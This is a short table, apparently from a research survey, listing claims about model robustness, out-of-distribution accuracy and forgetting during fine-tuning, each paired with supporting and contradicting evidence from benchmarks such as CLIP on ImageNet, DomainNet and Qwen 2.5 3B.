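| A larger backbone is more robust | CLIP on ImageNet; attacks and artificial damage | DINO on Camelyon with few labels |
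| The method's gain grows with model size | CLIP on ImageNet, in most comparisons; TRADES against classic adversarial training | TRADES had no clear average advantage on attention-based networks |
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | DomainNet with a supervised ViT; most BOSS tests | ANLI over part of its range; FTP on far visual questions |
| Staying close to the original outputs limits forgetting | SFT and RL on small language models; CLIP with output or feature penalties | KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting in Qwen 2.5 3B |
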